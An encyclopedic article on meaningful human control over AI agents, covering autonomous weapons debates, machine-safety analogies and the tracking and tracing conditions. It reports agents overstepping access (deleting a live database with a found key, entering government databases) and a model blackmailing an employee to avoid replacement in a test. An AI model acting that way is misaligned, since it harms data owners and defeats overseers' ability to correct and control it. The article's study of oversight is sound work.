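# Meaningful human control over AI agents

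## AI agents and the origin of the phrase "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control over an automated system is real as well as formal. The system's actions respond to human reasons, and a person can be held responsible for them. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to cars, medical software and, most recently, AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and taking them through software tools without being instructed at each step.

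An AI agent edits files, sends messages or books meetings itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. How the agent works determines what a person can still control along the way.

### How an agent works

An agent combines a large language model, the text-generating software behind chatbots, with a program called the harness. The model produces text, including requests to use tools, such as reading a file, running a command or searching for a phrase. The harness carries out each request and returns the result to the model as new input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe this loop as plan, act, observe, repeat. They count a system as an agent only if it has such a loop, because the loop lets it notice when one strategy fails and try another.

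The developer documentation of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, traces a small job through the loop. A programmer asks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) The job takes four turns:

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output: three failures.
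2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests. The harness returns both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model produces a closing message with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

The programmer wrote one sentence that did not specify the files to read, the fault or the fix. The model's output determined these turn by turn, based on what the tools returned. A larger job, such as restructuring a module and updating its tests, can require dozens of tool calls in sequence.

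She could have stepped in at several points described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Before the run, she can write standing rules, block certain tools, cap the spending or the number of turns, or ask for a plan and read it before any file changes. A cap of two turns would have stopped this job before the edit. During the run, the harness can pause before an action and show her a permission prompt, which asks her to approve that one action. If she refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach. She can also halt the agent with a keystroke, or type a correction that reaches the model once the current tool calls finish. Afterwards, she can read the changes and restore the files from saved copies, but these copies can't undo changes to a remote database or a live service.

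Much of this is optional. In recent versions of Claude Code, an ordinary interactive session starts in a mode where a software classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. The programmer sees few prompts unless she changes the setting.

### Three positions for a person

Three terms cover most arrangements for human control. With a **human in the loop**, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With **anticipatory oversight**, a person controls the agent in advance by setting its goals, its limits and the conditions under which it must ask.

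People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop if the system waits for her, and on the loop if it carries on. By this test, a compulsory sign-off puts her in the loop however routine it has become, while a short window in which she may veto puts her on the loop, even if the two feel much the same to her. Baum and Laux treat anticipatory oversight as a special kind of on-the-loop control in which nobody is watching at the moment of action. Their example is a self-driving car whose driver has all three kinds of control. She is in the loop for lane changes, which the car asks her to confirm, and on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless she overrides it. In an emergency the car brakes faster than she could react, but she has some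 control over the braking too if she can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes engage.

None of these positions guarantees that the person achieves anything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, points out that each gives the person different information. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the survey calls the exchange notification rather than control. More than a decade earlier, weapons campaigners had faced the same problem, that a person can be present without being in control.

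### The campaign over autonomous weapons

In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that the operation of its weapons would "always be under human control". Its Ministry of Defence had been less firm in a 2011 doctrine note. The ministry described a drone that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

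Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, set the two statements side by side and asked the government to say what it meant by control. The group itself demanded "meaningful human control over individual attacks". A person planning an attack would need adequate information about the target area, the system's reasons for suggesting a given object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive act, and those who judged the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome. The paper added that setting the parameters of a weapon's mission, which somebody always does, is not enough on its own. At the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the group's director, Thomas Nash, warned that without a definition Britain risked "sleepwalking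 into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons", according to IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*.

Article 36 got diplomats to use the phrase "meaningful human control", but it probably did not coin it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), found the phrase in an article on robotic warfare from 2001/2002.

The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out control that exists only in name. A briefing by Article 36 (2014) for delegates to United Nations talks in Geneva described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. By Baum and Laux's test she is in the loop, since no shot is fired unless she presses the button, but she has no real control. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, calls such a person a "human rubber stamp" and adds that she will probably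 take the blame when something goes wrong.

Control depends on time and space as well as information. The 2014 briefing discussed sensor-fused weapons, which a commander fires over a chosen area to strike the first object whose heat signature matches a stored profile. A tractor or a school bus might match. If the area is small and the search short, the commander can know what is there and foresee what the weapon will hit. A later paper by Article 36 (2016) argued more generally that, in environments of equal complexity, a weapon is less predictable, and so less under control, when it covers a wider area and operates independently for longer. Both the surroundings and the commander's intention may change after the launch.

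### Attempts to give the phrase content

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, began with what gives people control over any technology. They named four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting;
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene;
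- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes applied these elements to a weapon's whole life, from design and training through use to the inquiry afterwards, but they did not accept control at one stage as a substitute for control at another. The laws of war place duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes read this as requiring human judgment for each attack. On their reading, a general who approves a campaign has not thereby controlled each strike within it, and a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They conceded that nobody has settled where one attack ends and the next begins, and they worried that autonomous weapons could lead people to broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single judgment covered a great many strikes.

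Amoroso and Tamburrini gave up on a single standard for all weapons. They adapted a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the targets and starts any attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve before the attack |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person can override it |
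| L5 | A program does both, with no human part after planning and activation |

The proposal's default is L1 or L2. Less human control is acceptable only under exceptions that states agree on and write as if-then rules, based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves. For a system that defends an occupied site against incoming missiles, for instance, a human veto (L4) may be enough. L5 never counts as meaningful control. These rules are harder to negotiate than a slogan, but they avoid a problem with uniform standards, which tend either to forbid missile defences that hardly anyone objects to or to allow weapons that search for targets among civilians.

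### Why diplomats liked a vague phrase

Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X thinks it requires an informed person to approve every action, State Y thinks a person with a veto is enough, and State Z thinks it is enough that people wrote the program. She thinks this ambiguity may be a strength, because states often accept a broad principle first and argue over its content later, as they did with the right to life. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, makes a similar point about the laws of war, which forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. Precision also had a drawback, because large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards that participants proposed in Geneva in 2014, an observation UNIDIR credits to the analyst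 Paul Scharre.

Article 36 acknowledged that the phrase was vague. Its 2016 paper says that "meaningful" mainly shows that further definition is needed, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have been just as open to interpretation. Critics reply that the definition is still missing. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word too vague to be useful in practice, since some people take it to require a hand on the trigger and others find it in an engineer's code, and argues that the ambiguity now hinders international consensus. The record supports both sides. The phrase gave states with little else in common something to discuss, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that they still invoke it regularly but disagree about what it requires. That ambiguity doesn't help someone deploying a software agent, who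 has to choose specific settings.

### From weapons to software agents

The phrase spread beyond weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* describes its use in discussions of self-driving cars and AI in medicine, and Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, applied it to AI development in general. Meanwhile, philosophers gave it a more precise meaning based on two conditions called tracking and tracing.

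AI agents combine several older ideas of the human's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three of them: the operator who must prevent accidents, from aviation; the person who authorises consequential actions, from autonomous weapons; and the person whose feedback can train the next model, from machine learning. The user of an agent inherits all of these jobs while trying to get her own work done, and the agent produces intermediate steps faster than she can properly review them.

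The weapons debate also focused on control over a particular unit, the attack, even if its boundaries were unclear. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents offer no comparable unit. They take many very small actions, each with little at stake, whose combined effect can still be severe. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines requests, processing dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students, journalists and collaborators, who have different claims to confidential information. If she approves every item, she loses most of the benefit of delegating. If she reviews general patterns now and then, she may discover a damaging run of replies only after the harm is done.

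Baum and colleagues conclude that she should exercise more of her control beforehand, through rules, limits and escalation conditions, which tell the agent when to stop and hand a decision back to her. This comes close to the setting of mission parameters that Article 36 rejected as insufficient in 2013. It gives her more control than that, because the agent must return to her in the cases she has named, and she inspects the results and revises the rules between runs. Most of what a correspondence agent does is also far less grave than a missile strike. But the campaigners' reasoning about area and duration still applies. A person can foresee roughly what an agent will do in ten minutes with a narrow task and a few tools, but much less of what it will do in a week with an open-ended goal and access to her accounts.

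## How controlling an agent differs from controlling a power saw or a CNC mill

An AI agent's user decides much less about how the work proceeds than people do with a power saw or a CNC (computer numerical control) mill. A carpenter steers the saw by hand through every cut, and the mill shapes metal by following a program that somebody wrote beforehand. Both machines are very dangerous, but people already control them well.

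### Guiding a saw

A carpenter with a hand-held circular saw marks a line on a board and pushes the blade along it. The motor supplies speed and force, and she steers. If the blade drifts, she sees it at once and corrects it or lets go.

American workplace rules rely on this closeness. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Hand and Portable Powered Tools and Other Hand-Held Equipment* requires circular saws to have a switch that cuts the power as soon as the operator stops pressing it. Drills may have a catch that keeps them running, provided the same finger can release it in one movement, but the rules don't allow one on circular saws. A circular saw's lower guard must also snap back over the teeth when the blade leaves the wood. By Baum and Laux's test for software, the carpenter is in the loop at every moment, because the saw stops if she does nothing.

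### Programming a mill

A CNC mill moves a spinning cutter to positions given as coordinates. Kramer, Proctor and Michaloski (1994), in *The NIST RS274/NGC Interpreter*, describe software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that reads machining programs and drives a mill. These three lines come from a session they recorded:

```
g1 x3 y1 f20.0
m6 t2
m2
```

The first line moves the cutter in a straight line to the point 3 inches along one axis and 1 inch along another, at 20 inches a minute. The second stops and retracts the spindle, returns the old tool to its slot, and loads tool number 2. The third ends the program. The documentation of LinuxCNC, a machine controller whose language is based on the same code, still explains the "g1" command in almost the same words.

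Together, these lines specify the end point, the speed and the tool, but not what the part is for. When the operator in the recorded session typed "t2" without the "m6" that orders a tool change, the software returned an error and did nothing, instead of inferring that she probably wanted the tool changed.

A programmer can check a program before cutting any metal, because one version of the NIST software prints each movement instead of sending it to the motors. The commanded path is also the same each time the program runs, although a blunt cutter or a badly clamped block can still spoil a part. Two earlier translators for a related dialect, one written in LISP and one in C, even produced the same commands as each other from any given program.

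When the NIST software runs a program from a file, it exits at the first error, because the operator may not be watching and the workpiece may already be ruined. When an operator types commands, each one needs a second confirmation, because a wrong command can be disastrous.

Physical barriers protect people near the cutter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, describes the interlock, a device that prevents dangerous movement until a guard is closed and triggers a stop if the guard opens. A spindle takes time to slow down, so if someone could reach it too soon, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. Most machines also need an emergency stop. Once pressed, it stays engaged until someone deliberately resets it, and resetting it allows the machine to be restarted but does not restart it.

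### Giving an agent a goal

Ordinary software, like a CNC mill, follows steps set in advance. Trent (2026) writes in *Don't Blame the Bot* that programmers gave such software both a goal and a method, whereas they give an agent a goal and often leave out the method. The model then works out the method during the run, so nobody can read the full list of steps beforehand, and a second run may take different steps.

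*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident from April 2026 in which such a route ended with a coding agent deleting the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the key to delete the storage volume that held the database. The NIST software would have printed an error message and exited in the same position.

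| | Hand-held saw | CNC mill | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the goal | The operator | The designer of the part | The user, often loosely |
| Who fixes the steps | The operator, during each cut | The programmer, before the run | The model, during the run |
| Can anyone inspect the steps beforehand? | No, but the operator sees each cut as she makes it | Yes, line by line or in simulation | Only a plan, which the agent may depart from |
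| Does a second run repeat the first? | Roughly, depending on her skill | Yes, as far as the commanded path goes | Not reliably |
| How a fault usually arises | A slip, a wrong mark or a bad blade | A wrong line, a wrong setting or a worn part | A poor choice where the instructions were silent |
| What stopping leaves behind | A partly cut board | A partly cut part, perhaps ruined | Changed files, sent messages and placed orders |

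### One shelf bracket, made three ways

Suppose a woman needs an L-shaped bracket to hold up a shelf of books. If she uses a power saw, she chooses the wood, lengths and angles herself, draws the pieces on a board and cuts them out. If one arm comes out short, she probably knows why, because she watched the blade leave the line.

With a CNC mill, the operator draws a bracket, turns the drawing into a program and has the software print the movements. The line "g1 x3 y1 f20.0" might cut one edge. If an earlier command left the mill in millimetre mode, that line moves the cutter towards 3 millimetres on the x-axis instead of 3 inches, and the bracket is useless. But the operator can trace the fault to one setting, and once she corrects it, the cutter will follow the right path for the next fifty brackets.

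With an agent, she types a request for a bracket that will hold 40 kilograms, cost less than £60 and be ready by Friday. The agent can use a design program, the mill and her account with a metal supplier, and she has told it that it can change the design. The supplier has no aluminium until the following week, so the agent switches to steel. Because steel is stronger, the agent makes the arms narrower, which means moving the screw holes. The supplier sells steel plate only in packs of four, so the agent orders four. It then writes a machining program and the mill runs it.

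The bracket was ready on Thursday, cost £52 and could hold the books. But its holes missed the timber studs in her wall, and the shelf was in a damp cellar where plain steel would rust. She had mentioned neither the studs nor the damp.

The problem came from decisions her request left open, not from a slip of her hand or an error in the machining program. Some of those decisions, such as the change of metal, affected what she was getting as well as how the mill made it. Even if she had stopped the agent on Tuesday night, the steel would still have been on its way.

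She did have one good opportunity to intervene. The last thing the agent produced before the cutting was an ordinary machining program, which she could have simulated as she would her own. The simulation would have shown her that the holes were in the wrong place, though not that the agent had changed the metal or ordered three spare plates.

### The argument that agents are only tools

Many engineers and critics would answer that this is a story about a careless tool user. They would argue that agents have no purposes of their own and so, like other tools, extend the will of the people who use them. On this view, the ordinary rules for tool users are enough to govern agents.

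Comparing agents to power tools is appealing partly because it leads to good engineering advice, whatever one thinks of the philosophy. In *Agents are power tools*, an essay for GitHub's research group GitHub Next, Peli de Halleux compares agents to chainsaws, which are fast, useful and dangerous in careless hands. He compares fixed agent workflows, where people define the setup and constraints, to machine tools such as the stationary saw in a mill. He argues that teams that think of agents as people optimise for personality instead of safety and precision. Another essay, *AI agents are power tools*, adds that a table saw works best with a fence to guide the wood, and that software tests do the same job for a coding agent.

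The argument also has a moral motive. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete their assigned tasks. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that the word "rogue" excuses the company, since nothing seems to have restricted the agents from doing this. Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls the company negligent and compares its experiments to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one gets through. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reports a similar view that month from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that human operators are accountable for what such systems do.

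These writers are right to reject the excuse, because somebody at PocketOS had created a key that could delete live data and left it where the agent could find it. But we can hold people responsible without believing that an agent works like a saw.

#### Do agents extend the user's will?

A power saw extends its user's will, since the carpenter wills each movement of the blade. A CNC mill does so less directly, because its programmer has already decided where the cutter goes. An agent extends its user's will only as far as that will reaches. Suppose a woman asks an agent for a strong, cheap bracket by Friday and gets one. If she had no wish about steel, then any decision the agent made about steel did not extend her will.

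Kaminski (2026), in *Woodworking Tools and Knowledge Tools*, makes the best case that controlling an agent is like controlling a workshop machine. He compares an agent to a programmable workshop in which the owner designs, simulates and presses "Run", and he concludes that she is still the woodworker. He also says that he often doesn't know about the code his agent writes or how it ran. A mill's owner may not have read her program either, but somebody fixed the mill's movements before the run. Kaminski could fairly reply that he cares about the finished work, not the code. That is reasonable when he can judge the result by looking at it, as with a blog post, but less reassuring when the code might have deleted something along the way.

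#### Do agents lack purposes of their own?

Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, tries to take the mystery out of agents. He imagines a macro, a recorded series of office-software commands, that emails a friend for help with some code, runs whatever code comes back, and emails the friend again with the output if it fails. Replace the friend with a chatbot, he writes, and you have an agent. The paper *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy: agency requires an intention of one's own, whereas AI systems receive theirs from outside and behave deterministically. (The determinism is doubtful in practice, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but the argument can do without it.)

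In a staged test, an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, deny that this shows the model has a will of its own. In their view, language models are "plot extenders", which continue a story from whatever context they receive and cannot check whether the story still makes sense.

Even if they are right, this supports the tool argument less than it seems to. If an agent carries out a plan without being able to question it, someone else has to question it, and more often than with a human assistant. An agent without purposes can also still have intermediate aims. The PocketOS agent may have wanted nothing, but its actions served the aim of getting past the credential problem, by means that no person had chosen. Whether that aim counted as a purpose made no difference to the company's control over its database.

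#### Are the ordinary rules enough?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that for machines such as old cars and refrigerators, we generally hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. Much of this applies to agents too. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, writes that a company's liability under US consumer protection law covers the actions of its autonomous agents. He adds that criminal hacking laws may not reach that far, which would be unsurprising because such crimes usually depend on what a person intended.

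The rules work less well when an agent makes many choices between the request and the harm. No specification covered the workshop agent's choice of metal, so it is hard to show that the agent departed from one. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's general prompt may not be enough to establish direct liability, because the system's own decisions, and the further agents it starts, make it harder to trace what caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the result a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody is responsible, and argues that the gap widens when agents hire people to carry out tasks. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) accepts that treating AI as a tool keeps responsibility with people, but argues that opaque and partly autonomous systems make this arrangement harder to maintain.

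Lawmakers could close most of these gaps by making whoever deploys an agent liable for everything it does. This might well be a good rule, since it would settle who pays and give companies a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone control over the agent's steps. Davies argues that someone who repeatedly runs an unpredictable function and feeds its output back in can't complain that the outcome was unpredictable. This is a sound reason to blame the user for letting the loop run so long, but it also implies that she didn't direct the outcome. She is responsible for having delegated the task, unlike a carpenter, who is responsible for a crooked cut because she made it.

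### What the user leaves open

The main weakness in the tool argument is that agents, unlike tools, can make decisions their users left open. If no line is marked, the person holding the saw has to decide where to cut. The NIST software stopped at the incomplete "t2". An agent given an incomplete request will often fill in the rest and carry on, which is why people want one. De Halleux himself writes that agents can "move quickly through ambiguity".

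Instructions for a mill can leave questions open too. The specification for the NIST language did not make clear in what order a mill should carry out several commands on one line, and the order matters because the spindle should be turning before the cutter meets the metal. Kramer and colleagues chose one order for every program and published it, so a programmer can look it up and plan around it. An agent's choice of steel applies only to one job, and the user may learn of it only from the finished bracket.

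In this respect an agent is more like a hired joiner, who would also have picked a metal without asking. But a good joiner might have looked at the cellar wall first, and he can be sued, or at least not hired again. An agent can't be fired or called before a regulator, as Trent points out. Its user gives it the freedom she would give a contractor, but she remains as answerable for what it does as she would be for her use of a saw.

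### What carries over from machine safety

Machine designers have long worked to make powerful equipment safe around people who get tired or distracted, and some of their methods suit agents well. The European Union regulation requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards or reduce them through design, then to add protective measures such as guards, and only then to warn users about the remaining risks. For the agent in the workshop, the best protection against a ruinous order is an account that cannot spend more than £60. The next best is a purchasing system that holds any order until she confirms it. An instruction in the prompt to be careful with money is the easiest of the three to write, but it is only a warning and so comes last.

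The same regulation requires guards that are hard to bypass. It also requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change how they operate, to stay within a "defined task and movement space". For a software agent, the nearest equivalent to that space is the set of files, accounts and keys it can use. PocketOS had a boundary between testing and live data, but a key in a stray file let the agent cross it.

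Interlocks also carry over to agents. The Code of Federal Regulations requires that a high-velocity fastening tool, which drives studs into walls with an explosive charge, be unable to fire unless the operator presses it against a surface with at least five pounds more force than its own weight. A company could similarly use a check that the agent cannot switch off to prevent it from releasing software until the tests pass.

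Machine designers expect less of emergency stops than many people do. The international standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), exempts hand-held machines and any machine where a stop would not reduce the risk. An earlier edition (ISO, 1996) requires the stop to override every other function but forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. The European regulation also treats the stop as a backup. It requires stop controls on machines designed to work together to be able to halt any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. If an agent has started other agents or scheduled later jobs, its stop control likewise needs to be able to halt any that would be dangerous if they continued, though stopping software raises difficulties of its own.

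Other machine safeguards depend on physical properties that agents lack. A fence around a mill keeps everyone's hands out, whatever they are doing. A safeguard on an agent often has to distinguish between actions that look identical, since deleting a storage volume may be routine in a test system and ruinous in a live one. A mill is also usually safe once it has stopped and the power is off, whereas stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave things worse than if it had finished or never started.

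Machine rules also assume that a manufacturer can define a product's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test it within them. This is feasible for a mill, but much harder for an agent sold as able to do almost any office task. The European regulation, which becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027 according to a guide by Pilz (2023), mostly covers equipment with moving parts. It might cover an agent that ran the mill, but it would not cover one that only ordered the steel.

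The regulation requires more than barriers for machines that adapt their own behaviour. It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times, and, where relevant, the machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. The second requirement would have helped the woman in the workshop more than any guard. Her agent stayed under budget, used only the accounts she had given it and hurt nobody, so every safeguard could have worked perfectly and still left her with a rusting bracket that didn't fit her wall.

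## When control counts as meaningful

Guards and spending caps kept the workshop agent within its limits, but they did not connect its choice of steel with the damp cellar where the shelf was going. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), now the main philosophical account of the subject, sets out two conditions for such a connection. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control. **Tracking** requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. **Tracing** requires that at least one person in the design or use of the system understands it and can properly answer for what it does. Neither condition requires anyone to press a button or watch while the system acts.

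### Borrowing from the free will debate

Philosophers had long argued about when people control their own actions. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic woman may know she ought to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, because her phobia doesn't respond to her reasons. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, however, is still responsible for the result, because they chose to decide that way.

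Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines by treating the machine as part of the process through which a person acts. Their "system" therefore includes more than the device. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) explain that a driving system includes the driver, the car, the road, the signs and the traffic laws. Changing the surroundings can therefore improve control. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane.

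### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman is watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leaves the room. While she is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. She comes back, sees him serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. This year's match resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

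The condition on machines has the same form. In simplified terms, a system tracks a human reason R, which calls for behaviour B, if two conditionals hold:

- if R applied, the system would do B;
- if R did not apply, the system would not do B.

The system must track the relevant facts as well as the reasons. A weapon, for example, has to detect whether children are near a target and respond as its commander would want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an imperfect system that works by probabilities can qualify, but people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

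Good results aren't enough. In a well-known example from machine learning, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies and gets every new picture right, but it does this by detecting snow, which happened to be behind most of the wolves. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The workshop agent clearly fails the test, because it chose steel for a damp cellar just as it would have for a dry one. The agent had no way of knowing about the damp, but on this account the failure belongs to the whole arrangement, including a request that left out the damp and a process that gave nobody a reason to mention it.

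### Tracing

Tracing starts from the observation that people can be responsible for things they could not control at the time. A driver may be too drunk to control her car when she hits someone, but we trace her responsibility back to when she chose to drink, knowing she would drive.

Responsibility for what a machine does usually traces back through several people. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, and that its designers have a duty to make that check possible. If he did his part and the designers didn't, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them.

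The condition has two parts. Someone must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but, because they lack training, think the weapon is more capable than it is. Everyone means well, but nobody meets both parts of the condition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

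They also want tracing to help prevent harm, as well as help investigators find a culprit. Someone who understands a system and knows that she will have to answer for it has both the means and the motive to keep it from causing harm.

#### One condition without the other

Imagine that an animal shelter uses the wolf-and-husky program to decide which animals go to a sanctuary and which go to families. The engineer who runs it knows that it identifies wolves by the snow in their photos, so it may send a wolf photographed on grass to a family. She accepts that she would be to blame, but she keeps using the program because the replacement is late. The tracing condition is met because she understands the program and can answer for it, but the tracking condition is not, because the program sorts animals by the backgrounds of their photos.

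Suppose the shelter buys a better program, which responds to the animals themselves and would sort them correctly in any setting. The engineer has left. The supplier assumes that someone at the shelter checks each result, while the staff believe the program can't be wrong. Tracking holds, since the program does what the shelter's reasons require, but tracing fails. This may cause no harm for a long time. But if a new kind of crossbreed starts to arrive, nobody is in a position to see that the program may no longer work.

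### Proximal and distal reasons

A single action often has many reasons. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. **Proximal reasons**, such as the intention to brake, are simple and lie close to one action. **Distal reasons** include plans, values and social norms, and they affect behaviour only through more proximal reasons. A reason's place on the scale depends on its position relative to other reasons, not on how soon the system responds. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

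In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry crossing the road after its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car was responsive to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car was not designed to respond to that plan when he stopped paying attention. It could not detect that he was unable to step in. A car designed around his plan might have slowed down after he ignored its warnings, and then stopped in the emergency lane.

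*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) examines in detail a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for conflicts between proximal and distal reasons. The system should set aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follow the most proximal reason that remains. In their example, a driver, Lucy, wants to take the wheel, and her car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish to drive now conflicts with her safety.

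People often have no proximal control and don't miss it. Train passengers, for example, choose a destination but not the speed or the track. But they know where the train will go, while someone who gives an agent a goal may know much less about what the agent will end up doing.

#### An agent that passes every test

Suppose a clinic manager asks a coding agent to build a page where patients can cancel appointments, and gives it forty tests the page must pass. The agent's page has a button that removes the appointment and emails the patient, and it passes all forty tests. But the manager wanted the page so that people on the waiting list could take the cancelled appointments. The agent's page leaves those slots closed, and none of the tests checked for that.

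The agent tracked her proximal reasons but not the distal one. If her test had required a text message instead of an email, the agent would have built that. But if she had wanted to keep the cancelled slots empty, perhaps to give her doctors a rest, it would have produced the same page.

If the agent had just happened to reopen the slots, for example because most booking software does, she would not have had control. She would have got what she wanted, but only in the way that the first program got its huskies right. Her reason would have played no part, and the agent could get her next unusual request wrong.

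Some failures show up only across many actions. Baum and colleagues return to the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are her students, because students tend to write at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising them and would reject the pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

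### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Tracing is meant to prevent the **responsibility gap**, in which nobody is responsible for a harm. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for learning machines, whose makers can't fully predict their behaviour. Robert Sparrow turned it into an argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the argument, the laws of war require that someone can justly answer for every death. Sparrow found good objections to holding the designers and programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible, and concluded that armies should not send such machines into battle.

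Kozlovski uses a civilian case to separate three senses of "responsible". Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects April, a job applicant, on the advice of a hiring program. The program is biased against Black women and gives no reasons for its advice, but it is accredited and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. April has suffered discrimination, but Herbert isn't responsible for it in any of the three senses. He isn't accountable, because he could not have known that he was discriminating, so it would be unfair to blame him. He isn't answerable, because he can't explain why the program ranked April low. The discrimination isn't attributable to him either, because the decision doesn't reveal anything about his own values.

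Perhaps this excuses people too quickly. Somebody at the company chose to buy a program that gives no reasons, much as the drunk driver chose to drink. Responsibility might trace back to that choice, but only if the buyer understood what the program might do. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, but Veluwenkamp notes that even they have a use for meaningful human control, because they still need the right person to be in control.

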